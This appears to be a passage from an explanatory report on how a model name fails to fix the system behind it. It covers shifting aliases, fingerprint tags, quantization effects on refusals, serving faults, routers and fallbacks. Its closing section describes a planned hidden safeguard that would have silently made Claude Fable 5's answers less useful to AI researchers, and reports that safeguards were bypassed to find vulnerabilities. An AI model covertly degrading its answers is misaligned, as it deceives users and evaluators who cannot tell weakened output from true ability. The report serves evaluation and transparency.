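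On 8 October 2026, Google announced that it was automatically routing requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash, and requests for gemini-3.5-flash to gemini-3.6-flash. It had released gemini-3.7-flash eight weeks earlier. In July, it had used gemini-3.5-flash as its example of a stable name.

A date in the name doesn't prevent this either. In May 2025 Google announced that the 25 March version of its Gemini 2.5 Pro preview "now points to" the 6 May version. In a forum thread, *What is the status of Gemini Pro 03-25 (free) -> 05-06 remapping?* (2025), one user reported seeing the new model shortly after the release and then the old one again, with the March label still on its responses. The date of the announcement was therefore not enough to tell which version had answered a given request. Developers urged Google to restore the March version and to redirect only names marked "latest".

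It can be unclear which model names a retirement covers. OpenAI's June 2026 notice lists the snapshot gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07 but not the alias gpt-5-mini, whereas its April 2026 notice lists many aliases next to their snapshots. One developer using the gpt-5-mini snapshot in production asked on OpenAI's forum, in *Clarification needed*, whether the alias would remain available.

### Ten versions of deepseek-chat

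The name deepseek-chat shows how far a moving alias can travel. DeepSeek's log dates ten releases under it in nineteen months:

| Date of change | Version behind deepseek-chat | Days until the next |
|---|---|---|
| 17 May 2024 | V2-0517 | 42 |
| 28 June 2024 | V2-0628 | 69 |
| 5 September 2024 | V2.5 | 96 |
| 10 December 2024 | V2.5-1210 | 16 |
| 26 December 2024 | V3 | 88 |
| 24 March 2025 | V3-0324 | 150 |
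| 21 August 2025 | V3.1 | 32 |
| 22 September 2025 | V3.1-Terminus | 7 |
| 29 September 2025 | V3.2-Exp | 63 |
| 1 December 2025 | V3.2 | 144 |

Half of these versions lasted about nine weeks or less, and some scored much higher than the version before. DeepSeek reported that the June 2024 release raised the score on a mathematics test from 55% to 71%, and that the March 2025 release raised it on AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, from 39.6 to 59.4. A score for "deepseek-chat" is therefore of little use without a date. With one, a reader can usually work out the version, provided that DeepSeek completed each switch on the day it logged.

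The log also contains at least one mistake. In January 2025 DeepSeek introduced deepseek-reasoner as its new model R1, but in the next sentence told programmers that this name would call V3.

In April 2026 DeepSeek pointed the name deepseek-chat to deepseek-v4-flash with its reasoning mode turned off, and scheduled the old name for retirement on 24 July. A week after that deadline, DeepSeek also changed the model behind the new name, replacing the preview with a version that had the same architecture and size but new post-training. It upgraded only the API and left the app and website on their existing models. In September it retired V4 Flash and temporarily routed deepseek-v4-flash to V4.1 Flash.

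### GPT-4o and GPT-5.6 Sol

According to Ristea and Mavroudis, OpenAI said that GPT-4o became sycophantic in April 2025 because a training update gave too much weight to short-term signs of user approval. Researchers who had tested the dated snapshot gpt-4o-2024-08-06 could identify their model more reliably than those who had used ChatGPT, because the snapshot predates the update and OpenAI offers snapshots as fixed versions. ChatGPT conversations had no comparable version identifier, so researchers who studied them could only go by the date.

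In the summer of 2026, the name GPT-5.6 Sol covered two versions at the same time. OpenAI brought Sol to paying ChatGPT users from 9 July, according to its release notes. On 6 August it gave ChatGPT Plus and Pro subscribers an updated version, while Codex and ChatGPT Work kept the July one. In the system card, OpenAI distinguishes the versions by month and states that the August versions do not replace the earlier ones.

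The month labels are useful because the scores differ a little. On prompts about biology with both peaceful and harmful uses, the July version avoided unsafe answers in 91.1% of cases and the August version in 94.5%. OpenAI describes the two as on par, and an outsider can't tell whether the gap is due to chance without knowing the number of prompts. But anyone who applied the August figure to Codex would put its rate of unsafe answers at 5.5%, when the July tests gave 8.9%.

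On the day of the August release, OpenAI also pointed chat-latest in the API to the newest model that Plus and Pro users had in ChatGPT. It recorded no change to gpt-5.6-sol. The model called "GPT-5.6 Sol" in ChatGPT was therefore probably available in the API as chat-latest, while gpt-5.6-sol still served the July weights. If so, a programmer who noticed a problem with Sol in ChatGPT and tried to reproduce it under the obvious API name, gpt-5.6-sol, would have tested a different model.

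### Counting OpenAI's configuration tags

Besides the model name, some OpenAI API responses include a field called system_fingerprint, a short tag that OpenAI describes as identifying the backend configuration that served the request. OpenAI advised developers to treat a new tag as a sign that the underlying system had changed. Ristea and Mavroudis tested whether the tag could serve as a stable reference.

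The researchers collected 69,600 tags between 11 March and 10 May 2026, or 11,600 for each of six model names. Each measurement sent the same prompt 100 times, with a fixed seed and a temperature (the setting for randomness in word choice) of zero. All requests came from one account in the United States and one stable internet address. Because the user's side was held constant, any variation had to come from OpenAI's side.

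| Name requested | Share of the commonest tag | Different tags |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 18.8% | 37 |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 14.8% | 77 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 10.2% | 129 |
| gpt-4o | 10.4% | 137 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 8.4% | 163 |
| gpt-4.1 | 7.2% | 223 |

These figures show how badly the tag would work as an alarm. If tag $k$ accounts for a share $p_k$ of the responses under a name, two responses picked at random have the same tag with probability

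$$\sum_k p_k^2 \;\le\; \max_k p_k \sum_k p_k \;=\; \max_k p_k.$$

For gpt-4o-2024-05-13, the steadiest of the six, two random responses from those two months would have different tags at least 81.2% of the time. For gpt-4.1, they would differ at least 93% of the time. Tags differ so often that developers can't use them to tell when something important has changed.

Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that the field is not a stable reference for evaluation claims, even under dated model names, and their data support this. The data do not show that OpenAI changed the weights behind those names, or that the model's behaviour changed. OpenAI has never publicly explained exactly what the tag encodes. If every group of machines or every software build has its own tag, hundreds of tags could belong to identical weights that give practically identical answers. The counts are also two-month totals, so they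 do not distinguish tags used at the same time from tags that replaced one another. Researchers could learn more by sending a large set of prompts, grouping the answers by tag, and checking whether answers differ more between tags than within one.

The tags were more informative about aliases. Of the 129 tags under gpt-4o-2024-08-06, 121 also appeared under gpt-4o, which fits OpenAI's documentation that the alias pointed to that snapshot. Those 121 made up 83% of the distinct tags seen under either name. gpt-4.1 and its dated snapshot shared 156 tags, or 68% of the distinct tags seen under either name. The other two dated versions of GPT-4o shared no tags with any other name. The tag therefore seems to depend on the snapshot, and a user could have compared tags to check which snapshot an alias pointed to. However, 67 of the tags under gpt-4.1 never appeared under its dated name, perhaps because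 the alias runs on more machines or because the sample missed rare tags.

This check is disappearing. OpenAI has deprecated the field, and its newer Responses API does not return it.

### The 2023 comparison of GPT-4 snapshots

The best-known attempt to measure how a model changes while its name stays the same is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023) by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou. They gave the same tasks to the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4. Accuracy in judging whether a number was prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of programming answers that ran exactly as written fell from 52% to 10%. Many people took this as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse.

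The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected to how the tests worked. Every number in the first version of the prime test was prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would score 100% and one that always answered "not prime" would score 0%, though neither could do the task. A change in the model's default guess could therefore look like a collapse in ability. On the programming test, the June snapshot had started putting formatting marks around its code, and the test counted those answers as failures even when the code was correct.

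Chen, Zaharia and Zou later added composite numbers to the question set, and accuracy still fell from 84% to 51% between the snapshots. The original questions had greatly exaggerated the decline, but the remaining drop was substantial and left accuracy near the level of guessing. The programming result was also real for anyone whose software ran the model's raw output directly. The study is good evidence that GPT-4's behaviour changed between the snapshots, but much weaker evidence that it lost ability.

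The comparison was possible because OpenAI kept both snapshots available under their own names. It shut down the March snapshot in March 2026 and scheduled the June snapshot for shutdown in October, so a new critic can no longer count on being able to rerun the tests.

### Moving names or pinned names

A strong argument for moving names is that repairs reach all users without any work on their part, as happened with the GPT-4o rollback. If the sycophantic version had been a pinned snapshot, customers of every business that had chosen it would have kept getting sycophantic answers until the business decided to switch. However, the same mechanism had also delivered the bad update to everyone.

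Frequent small model changes can also be easier to adapt to than one large change. A company that pinned gpt-5-2025-08-07 avoided unexpected changes for over a year, but it now has to test its product against a much newer model before the deadline. Pinning is also costly for the provider, which has to keep old models running for a shrinking number of users.

People who depend on test results need a model name to keep referring to the same configuration. In *Feature Request*, a researcher on OpenAI's forum asked for a dated version of GPT-5's chat model. The researcher accepted that OpenAI could keep its built-in system prompt secret, as long as the prompt and model behind published results did not change. A provider can therefore tie a result to a configuration without revealing what the configuration contains.

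Pinning a model version protects users less than they may expect, because providers also fix the parts around the weights. In March 2026 OpenAI fixed a bug in how GPT-5.4 processed images and told users they didn't need to do anything. In September, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, it fixed a worse image bug in both and recommended that people who use images rerun their evaluations. The model names stayed the same both times. The September notice is the better example to follow, because readers can tell from it that image scores from those three days may be too low.

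Providers can offer both kinds of name, and it is probably best to give most users a moving alias while keeping an old snapshot available for a while. When OpenAI moved its small voice models to new snapshots in January 2026, the previous ones remained callable until 23 July. For six months, anybody could run the same test on both versions, on the same day and with the same program, to see what the update had changed. DeepSeek's log shows no such overlap for deepseek-chat, and people who use a model only through a chat app usually don't get one either.

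## Changes in precision, hardware and serving software

A pinned identifier fixes at most the model's weights, and the same weights can give different answers on different machines. A language model does billions of multiplications and additions to pick each token (a word or piece of a word). The result depends slightly on how precisely the computer stores the numbers and on the order in which it adds them.

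### How the same weights give different answers

Large models commonly store each weight in 16 bits. Quantization reduces this to 8 or 4 bits, which saves memory and lets a company serve more users with the same chips. In a simple 4-bit method, the software divides the weights into groups of 64 and chooses sixteen evenly spaced values for each group. If the weights in a group range from −0.80 to 0.70, the permitted values are 0.10 apart, and a weight of 0.234 becomes 0.20. The software also stores a starting point and a spacing for each group, at 16 bits each, so the copy needs

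$$4 + \frac{16 + 16}{64} = 4.5$$

bits per weight instead of 16. More elaborate methods, such as AWQ and GPTQ, use sample texts to choose the rounded values.

Computers also round while they calculate, even when the weights are unchanged. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds the 8 to 1,000, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

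Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that the order of addition depends partly on how busy the server is. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and its arithmetic programs split up sums differently depending on the batch size. The same batch gives the same result every time, but users can't control how many other people are sending requests. A model can therefore answer the same question differently even at a temperature of zero, where it always picks the most likely token. According to a forum summary of the paper, the company ran one prompt 1,000 times on standard software and got 80 different answers. With "batch-invariant" programs, which add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the programs ran somewhat slower.

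Changing the chip can also change the order, because software libraries use different routines for different chips. The arithmetic units in different generations of NVIDIA chips also round differently, in ways that *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes as officially undocumented.

These differences are tiny, but they matter when two tokens are almost tied. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The runs chose different tokens, and their answers diverged from there because a model bases each token on the ones before it.

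Suppose that a change of hardware alters 0.1% of token choices, independently of one another. The chance that a 1,000-token answer contains at least one altered choice is

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.632,$$

so about 63% of such answers would differ somewhere, compared with about 10% of 100-token answers. Real token choices are not independent, since some texts contain many more near-ties than others, but measured rates can be even higher. Du and Khan (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, ran six models on identical hardware in two different 16-bit formats. Between 49% and 100% of prompts gave different outputs, depending on the model and the test.

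Scores can also change. Yuan and colleagues tried twelve combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. For one small reasoning model, accuracy on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9 points at 16-bit precision and none at 32-bit. The competition has only 30 problems, which helps explain the 9-point figure, since deciding each problem by a coin flip would produce about the same spread. On a 500-problem test, the standard deviation was 1 point.

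Mistakes in the software around the weights can have much larger effects. The tokenizer turns text into numbered tokens, and the chat template inserts markers that show where each speaker's turn begins. A model trained with one set of markers may not work properly with another. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an attempt to run Moonshot AI's model Kimi K2 on vLLM, an open-source serving program. On a set of 4,000 requests, Moonshot's own service produced 1,286 valid tool calls, which are instructions to run a tool such as a search engine, while the copy on vLLM produced 218.

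The main cause was a missing marker at the start of the model's turn. vLLM had dropped the setting that tells the template to add it, so the model continued the conversation as plain text instead of replying. The template also garbled empty messages, and vLLM discarded tool calls whose labels had a slightly unusual format. Fixing these problems raised the number of valid calls to about 1,000. Many of the remaining errors were calls to tools that were not in the request, which Moonshot's service prevents with an extra component that vLLM lacked.

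Sampling settings such as temperature can affect safety. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 always increased the average harmfulness of Llama-based models, but had no discernible effect on Mistral-based ones.

### When a different answer is a less safe one

A change in how a model is served can alter many of its replies without changing the overall rate of harmful ones, because replies may differ only in wording, and switches from refusal to harmful answer may be offset by switches the other way. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, found this pattern in 8-bit copies of three small chat models. Kaya gave the models harmful requests and forced the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, to see whether they would continue. Only 8%, 35% and 7% of the copies'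 replies matched the original's exactly, and the verdict on whether the reply was harmful changed for 9.6%, 10.1% and 3.0% of prompts. The overall rate of harmful replies moved by at most 1.2 percentage points, which is within chance.

Batch size seems to matter even less. In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026), automated scoring of three small models suggested that batching changed the verdict in 0.51% of safety tests. A manual check of 63 suspected changes confirmed only 17, which lowered the estimate to about 0.16%. Across a wider set of 15 models, 159 answers changed from compliance to refusal and 81 from refusal to compliance.

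At 4 bits, however, the overall rate can shift. Kaya's 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B continued 24.2% of the forced replies into harmful content, compared with 18.0% for the original. Kaya also read a sample and estimated the increase at 19.4 points, with a wide margin of error (6 to 33 points). The 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied with fewer jailbreak prompts than the original (34.8% versus 45.0%), but it also refused more harmless requests phrased like jailbreaks. A third model, Qwen3-4B, showed no significant change.

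Kaya then tested whether other errors of the same size would have the same effect. Six versions with shuffled or random errors had an average effect close to zero. Reversing the real rounding errors shifted behaviour in the opposite direction, and doubling them roughly doubled the effect. Both the pattern and the size of the rounding errors therefore matter. When Kaya halved the errors in Llama, a standard measure of how well the model predicts text barely changed, but the model still complied 5.8 points less often. A company that checks only text prediction could miss such a shift.

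*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) reports far larger drops in refusals. The study covers 51 combinations of model and format, with models of up to about 7 billion weights. In nine combinations, refusals fell by 12 to 68 points while the quality of the text held steady or improved. The study tested eleven AWQ and GPTQ copies, and seven of them were among these nine. In most of the 4-bit to 8-bit copies in GGUF, a format popular for running models on personal computers, refusals changed by less than 3 points.

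Kadadekar found that an AWQ copy of Llama-3.2-3B refused 23 points less often, while Kaya found no significant change in compliance for a different AWQ copy. Their prompts also differed, which may explain part of the gap. Two people who apply AWQ to the same model can end up with different rounding errors, so users cannot predict how a copy will behave from a label such as "4-bit AWQ".

Other studies found smaller and mixed effects. In *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B refused 37.3% of harmful medical requests at 16 bits and 30.7% at 4 bits, although its accuracy on medical questions had held up best of the five models. Refusal rates at 16 bits ranged from 10.2% to 74.9% across the models, so the choice of model mattered more than the precision. In *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026), GPTQ lowered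 the share of safe answers from 83.3% to 78.7% for Llama-3.1-8B but left it almost unchanged at 87% for Qwen2.5-7B.

Nearly all this evidence comes from small models, so it is a poor guide to how often quantization harms the largest commercial ones. But it does show that a safety result for the original weights may not hold for a 4-bit copy.

### Anthropic's three faults in 2025

In August and September 2025, Claude gave worse answers to some users because of three faults in how Anthropic served it. The company described them in unusual detail in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025).

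The first fault, which began on 5 August, misrouted some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for an upcoming version that could take in a million tokens at once. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, but a routine change to Anthropic's load balancing raised the share to 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users were affected much more than others. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, during the period had at least one message misrouted. The share of misrouted requests peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's Bedrock service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI.

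The second fault began on 25 August, when Anthropic misconfigured its servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. Tokens that should have been very unlikely occasionally got a high probability, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers and obvious errors in code. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

The third fault began with a rounding problem. Some steps in choosing a token ran at 16-bit precision and others at 32-bit, so they could rank different tokens as most likely, and the most likely token was sometimes dropped. Anthropic added a workaround in December 2024. In late August 2025 it rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing it had fixed the cause. This exposed a different bug, in a fast approximate method for finding the most likely tokens, which sometimes gave completely wrong results for certain batch sizes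 and model configurations. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in Opus 3 and Sonnet 4. It did not give the share of requests affected by the second or third fault.

Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and trial releases to small groups. These missed the faults partly because the results were noisy and Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The symptoms also differed between platforms, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Users started complaining in early August, but Anthropic only opened an investigation late that month.

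The company has since switched to the exact method for finding the most likely tokens, even though it is slightly slower, and added a test for unexpected characters. It also promised more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve real users. Continuous testing on those systems is probably the most important change, because a test sent directly to a correctly configured server would never have revealed the misrouting.

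Anthropic's account covers answer quality but gives no refusal rates. Safety could also have worsened. The first few tokens of a reply tend to determine whether a model refuses, so losing the most likely token there could turn a refusal into something else.

### The same model from different hosts

When a developer publishes a model's weights, any company can host the model with its own choice of precision, chips and software. Moonshot acknowledged in *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) that Kimi K2 performed inconsistently across hosts. Moonshot's vendor check sends each host a fixed set of requests (4,000, according to SourcePulse's *K2-Vendor-Verifier by MoonshotAI*). According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, the check then compares the resulting tool calls with those from Moonshot's own API.

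Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes a significant portion of the odd benchmark scores that users reported to wrong sampling settings. Moonshot's own API now enforces a temperature of 1.0 in Kimi's thinking mode, but the company still found widespread differences between hosts after that. Moonshot sells access to Kimi, so it has a commercial interest in showing that other hosts do worse. However, the faults that vLLM found and repaired are good evidence that the problem is real.

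Hosts also differ in how stable their answers are over time. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, repeatedly sampled answers from several hosts of one Kimi K2 version. In November 2025, nearly every new sample from DeepInfra was different enough to count as a change, while Moonshot's service showed no changes. A change at another host, Parasail, came from a move to different hardware after a machine failed. These measurements do not establish that the answers got worse, but safety test results from one host may not hold for the others, or for the same host a week later.

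Customers often can't find out the precision of the model they are using. Of the seven hosts that Abraham and Bucknall examined, only Together AI disclosed it for individual models. Together AI serves gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, in a 4-bit format called MXFP4, while Groq serves the same weights at an undisclosed precision. A host can save money by lowering a model's precision, and customers would struggle to notice from the text alone. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to tell the output of 8-bit copies from that of the originals, but the classifiers did no better than guessing.

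Hosts can keep offering a model after its developer has retired it. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, but AWS Bedrock listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. Abraham and Bucknall found a longer gap for Cohere's command-r-03-2024, which Cohere retired in September 2025 and Bedrock kept for another eleven months. These gaps give researchers more time to check old results, though only on the host's version of the system. They also mean that the public cannot tell from a developer's retirement notice when people will stop using the model.

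### How much variation to accept

An evaluator who required every served version to give exactly the same answers as the tested one would be too strict for most purposes. The rule would exclude harmless changes of chip, and most users get randomly sampled answers anyway. Its advantage is that any difference would reveal a change, and batch-invariant software makes it more realistic than it used to be. When Kadadekar reran 55 answers that had seemed to change with batch size, 22 changed again on standard software and none did on the batch-invariant version.

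It makes more sense to limit how much the rate of unsafe answers may change. Kaya counts two versions as equivalent if the 90% interval for the difference lies within 5 percentage points of zero. That margin is reasonable for a model that complies with 45% of jailbreaks. But if a model gives dangerous help in 1% of cases, a 5-point rise would take it to 6%, six times the original rate. Tests for severe harms need a much smaller margin and many more prompts. Even a perfect score on 3,000 independent prompts only shows, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 0.1%.

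The most efficient test sends the same prompts to both versions and counts the changes in each direction. Suppose that, out of $n = 1{,}000$ prompts, $b = 60$ go from safe to unsafe and $c = 40$ go from unsafe to safe. The shift and its approximate standard error are

$$\frac{b-c}{n} = 2 \text{ points}, \qquad \frac{\sqrt{b+c}}{n} = 1 \text{ point}.$$

The 90% interval runs from about 0.4 to 3.6 points, so the new version passes Kaya's test even though it is probably a little less safe. Five such changes in a row could add 10 points. Providers should therefore compare each new version with the one in the system card, not just with the version it replaces.

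Before release, a provider could first check that every server sends the model the same tokens for a given conversation, which would catch many template errors with little effort. It could then run the paired test through the service that customers will use, at realistic loads and for each combination of chip and precision. The prompts should include harmless requests, so that a model can't pass by refusing everything.

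According to its developer's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the Beam model refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests at 16-bit precision, 89.7% at 8-bit and 88.5% at 4-bit. Its willingness to answer harmless requests hardly changed. These figures combine all types of harm, so an improvement in one area could offset a decline in another.

When a model has many hosts, its developer can supply a test for them to run. Moonshot now gives hosts early access to new models so that they can check their systems before release. The full set of checks takes about 15 hours on two eight-chip servers. It covers sampling settings, images, mathematics, tool calls and coding, but not refusals, so a host could pass every check with a copy of Kimi that is less safe than the original.

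## Routing and fallback between models

A provider can put several sets of weights behind one model name and choose among them for each message, either to save money or to keep dangerous requests from reaching a powerful model. A score for any one of those models then applies to only some of the answers that users get under that name.

| Mechanism | What it does | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
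| Difficulty router (GPT-5) | Sends most questions to a fast model and hard ones to a slower reasoning model | One product name; ChatGPT later showed the model when the user hovered over a button |
| Safety router (ChatGPT, September 2025) | Moves sensitive or emotional messages to a model meant for them | No notice, but ChatGPT names the model when asked |
| Classifier with fallback (Claude Fable 5) | Hands a flagged request to a less capable model | A notice in the apps; in the API, by default, a refusal with a reason |
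| Hidden intervention (Claude Fable 5 at launch) | Keeps the same model but makes its answer less useful | Nothing |

### GPT-5's router

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, the name covered a fast model, a reasoning model and a router that chose between them. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), the choice depended on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools and any explicit request from the user, so typing "think hard about this" could select the reasoning model. Once people reached their usage limits, smaller "mini" versions answered their queries. In the notation of Ristea and Mavroudis, the context $c$ in $r(i;c)$ therefore included the wording of the question and how much the person had already used ChatGPT.

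OpenAI kept training the router on live data, such as how often users switched models by hand, which answers they preferred and how often the answers were correct. The share of questions going to each model could therefore change even if both models stayed the same. OpenAI announced this ongoing training in general terms, but a researcher would need the dates of changes to the router to match a result to a particular state of it.

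OpenAI ran its launch evaluations of GPT-5 at high reasoning effort, which it described as the upper bound of what a ChatGPT user might experience. The 94.6% it reported on the 2025 AIME math competition is therefore a poor guide to how ChatGPT handled math questions that the router sent to the fast model. OpenAI also reported that GPT-5's answers were about 45% less likely than GPT-4o's to contain a factual error, and about 80% less likely than o3's when GPT-5 used reasoning. Readers can't combine these figures into an error rate for ChatGPT as a whole, because they have different baselines and the announcement doesn't give the share of questions that each model answered.

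*From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a survey of OpenAI's models, argues that the company's presentation of GPT-5 deliberately blurs the definition of "model". That intent is hard to prove, and OpenAI named the separate models in its system card, but ChatGPT users saw one name. William Falcon, who runs the AI company Lightning AI, told Fortune (2025) that the idea of combining models dates from around 2018, and that outsiders can't know whether GPT-4 also used a router. If he is right, people can't assume that a name refers to a single model just because the provider has never mentioned a router.

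The Decoder reported that OpenAI soon let users choose "Fast" or "Thinking" instead of "Auto", and that hovering over the Regenerate button showed which model had written an answer. The model label was useful for research because testers could now record the model for each answer and report each model's results separately.

### Rerouting emotional conversations

On 2 September 2025, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, regardless of which model the user had selected. In OpenAI's tests, reasoning models had applied safety guidelines more consistently and had been harder to manipulate.

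Users noticed the switching on 27 September. The next day Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that OpenAI had started testing a safety router. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced his statement. Turley described the trigger as "sensitive and emotional topics", which is broader than acute distress. He said that the router worked message by message, that a switch was temporary, and that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked. According to The Decoder, users got no other notice.

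In *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, a pseudonymous user, Lex (2025), examined 48 exchanges using technical data that ChatGPT sends with its answers. Some answers came from gpt-5-chat-safety, a model OpenAI had not documented. In one case, the model Lex had chosen answered "Distil that last reply for me", but the safety model answered "That's amazing, Nexus. Distil it now for me". Nexus was Lex's name for the chatbot.

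Lex concluded that the router reacted to any sign of a personal relationship with the chatbot. Lex objected partly because paying customers were being given, without their consent, a different product from the one they had selected, which Lex thought might breach consumer law. Lex also resented the explanation because it implied that people who were friendly to a chatbot might be in crisis.

The logs are good evidence that a separate model answered some harmless messages, but much weaker evidence of what triggered the switch. They come from one user, and the two requests to "distil" also came at different points in a conversation. Lex somewhat overstates the conflict with OpenAI's announcement, which mentioned acute distress only as an example. Still, few readers would have expected a compliment to trigger the router.

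The switching could also mislead researchers. Suppose someone used ChatGPT that weekend to test whether GPT-4o encourages emotional dependence. The messages most relevant to the test were also the most likely to go to another model. If that model was safer, the test would have made GPT-4o look safer than it was. Testing GPT-4o's own weights would instead have overstated ChatGPT's danger to people in distress. A notice naming the model that answered would have prevented the first error without weakening the protection.

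### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic made Claude Fable 5 available to everyone. It gave Claude Mythos 5, which has the same weights but fewer safeguards, to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend critical software. It also planned a third version for selected biologists, without the biology safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones.

Fable's classifiers look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to distil Claude into a competing model. For cybersecurity, a small program called a probe monitors the model's internal activity on all traffic and passes suspicious conversations to a separate language model. The system then combines the results from both to decide whether to block.

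What happens to a flagged request depends on how the user reaches the model. According to Anthropic's system card, in the web, desktop and mobile apps the most recent Opus model (Opus 4.8 at launch) answers and the user gets a notice. In the API, the request fails by default and returns a reason. Developers can opt in to an automatic fallback, which is recorded in the response. The same request can therefore get an Opus answer in the app and a refusal in the API, both under the name Fable 5.

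Whether fallback is on makes a large difference to test scores. For the cybersecurity tests in its launch announcement, Anthropic set Fable to block without falling back, and Fable made no progress. In the system card, Anthropic assumes the fallback is on, so it rates Fable level with Opus 4.8. Mythos is far stronger than either. When asked to exploit known flaws in Firefox, Mythos produced a working attack in 221 of 250 attempts (88.4%), compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8.

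Anthropic did not publish cybersecurity scores for Fable with the fallback switched on, and relied instead on how often the classifiers fired. On ExploitBench, a test of attacks on the JavaScript engine in the Chrome browser, they flagged 407 of 410 attempts. This supports a rough comparison with Opus, but the flag came after an average of 27 turns. In live use, Fable, the stronger model, would have done the work up to that point, and Opus might get further from there than from a fresh start. Running the test on Fable with the fallback switched on would show whether it does.

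In everyday use the fallback is much rarer. In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of sessions had no fallback, and the company described Fable's performance in those sessions as effectively the same as Mythos's. But the rate differs greatly between users. At launch Fable passed most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, so a biologist who chose Fable for work would mostly have been using Opus.

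### The hidden safeguards

The first version of the card also described safeguards that users would not see. They applied to requests about developing frontier AI, such as building pretraining software or designing AI chips. Fable would still answer these requests, rather than refuse them or hand them to Opus, but Anthropic would make the answers less useful. The post *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) preserves the original passage.

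Anthropic listed three possible methods. Prompt modification changes the text the model receives. Steering vectors are numbers added to the model's internal activity to shift its behaviour in a chosen direction. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of weights and leaves the rest unchanged. This last method would have been hard to reconcile with Anthropic's promise that the weights behind an identifier stay fixed.

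Anthropic estimated that the safeguards would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations together sent 0.1% of all traffic, the safeguards could have weakened the responses to up to 30% of their requests, or up to 3% if they sent 1% of traffic.

The company restricted this work because it worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems without comparable safeguards. Its terms already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, but it expected some developers to ignore them.

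Willison objected to a model that silently corrupts its answers to slow down research that might conflict with Anthropic's goals. Many researchers were angry too, and within two days Anthropic changed the policy. It apologised and told WIRED, "We made the wrong tradeoff" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*). From that week, flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and the API would return a reason for refusing them.

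Anthropic said it had hidden the safeguards so that it could release the model sooner. Users who get a notice every time a classifier fires can keep rewording a request until the notice stops appearing, so a visible safeguard has to withstand probing, which takes time to get right. A hidden one can cover a narrower range of requests and cause fewer false positives. After the reversal, the company told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives as it refined its classifiers.

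The trade-off is real, but attackers can probe the cybersecurity and biology safeguards in the same way, and Anthropic had made those visible from the start, accepting more false alarms as a result. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction on AI development entirely.

Hidden safeguards are also particularly bad for outside evaluation, because a tester can't tell whether a poor answer means that the model lacks the ability or that Anthropic has weakened the answer. Researchers who measure how well a model can do AI research are among the most likely to trigger such a safeguard. Even an accurate record of which model answered would not help them, because Fable produced the weakened answers too. The rarity of the intervention is only partly reassuring, since any user who gets an odd answer about machine learning has reason to wonder whether a safeguard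 caused it.

### Changes in July and August

On 12 June the US government imposed export controls on both models after a report that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. It argued that weaker models could find the same flaws, but still trained a new classifier.

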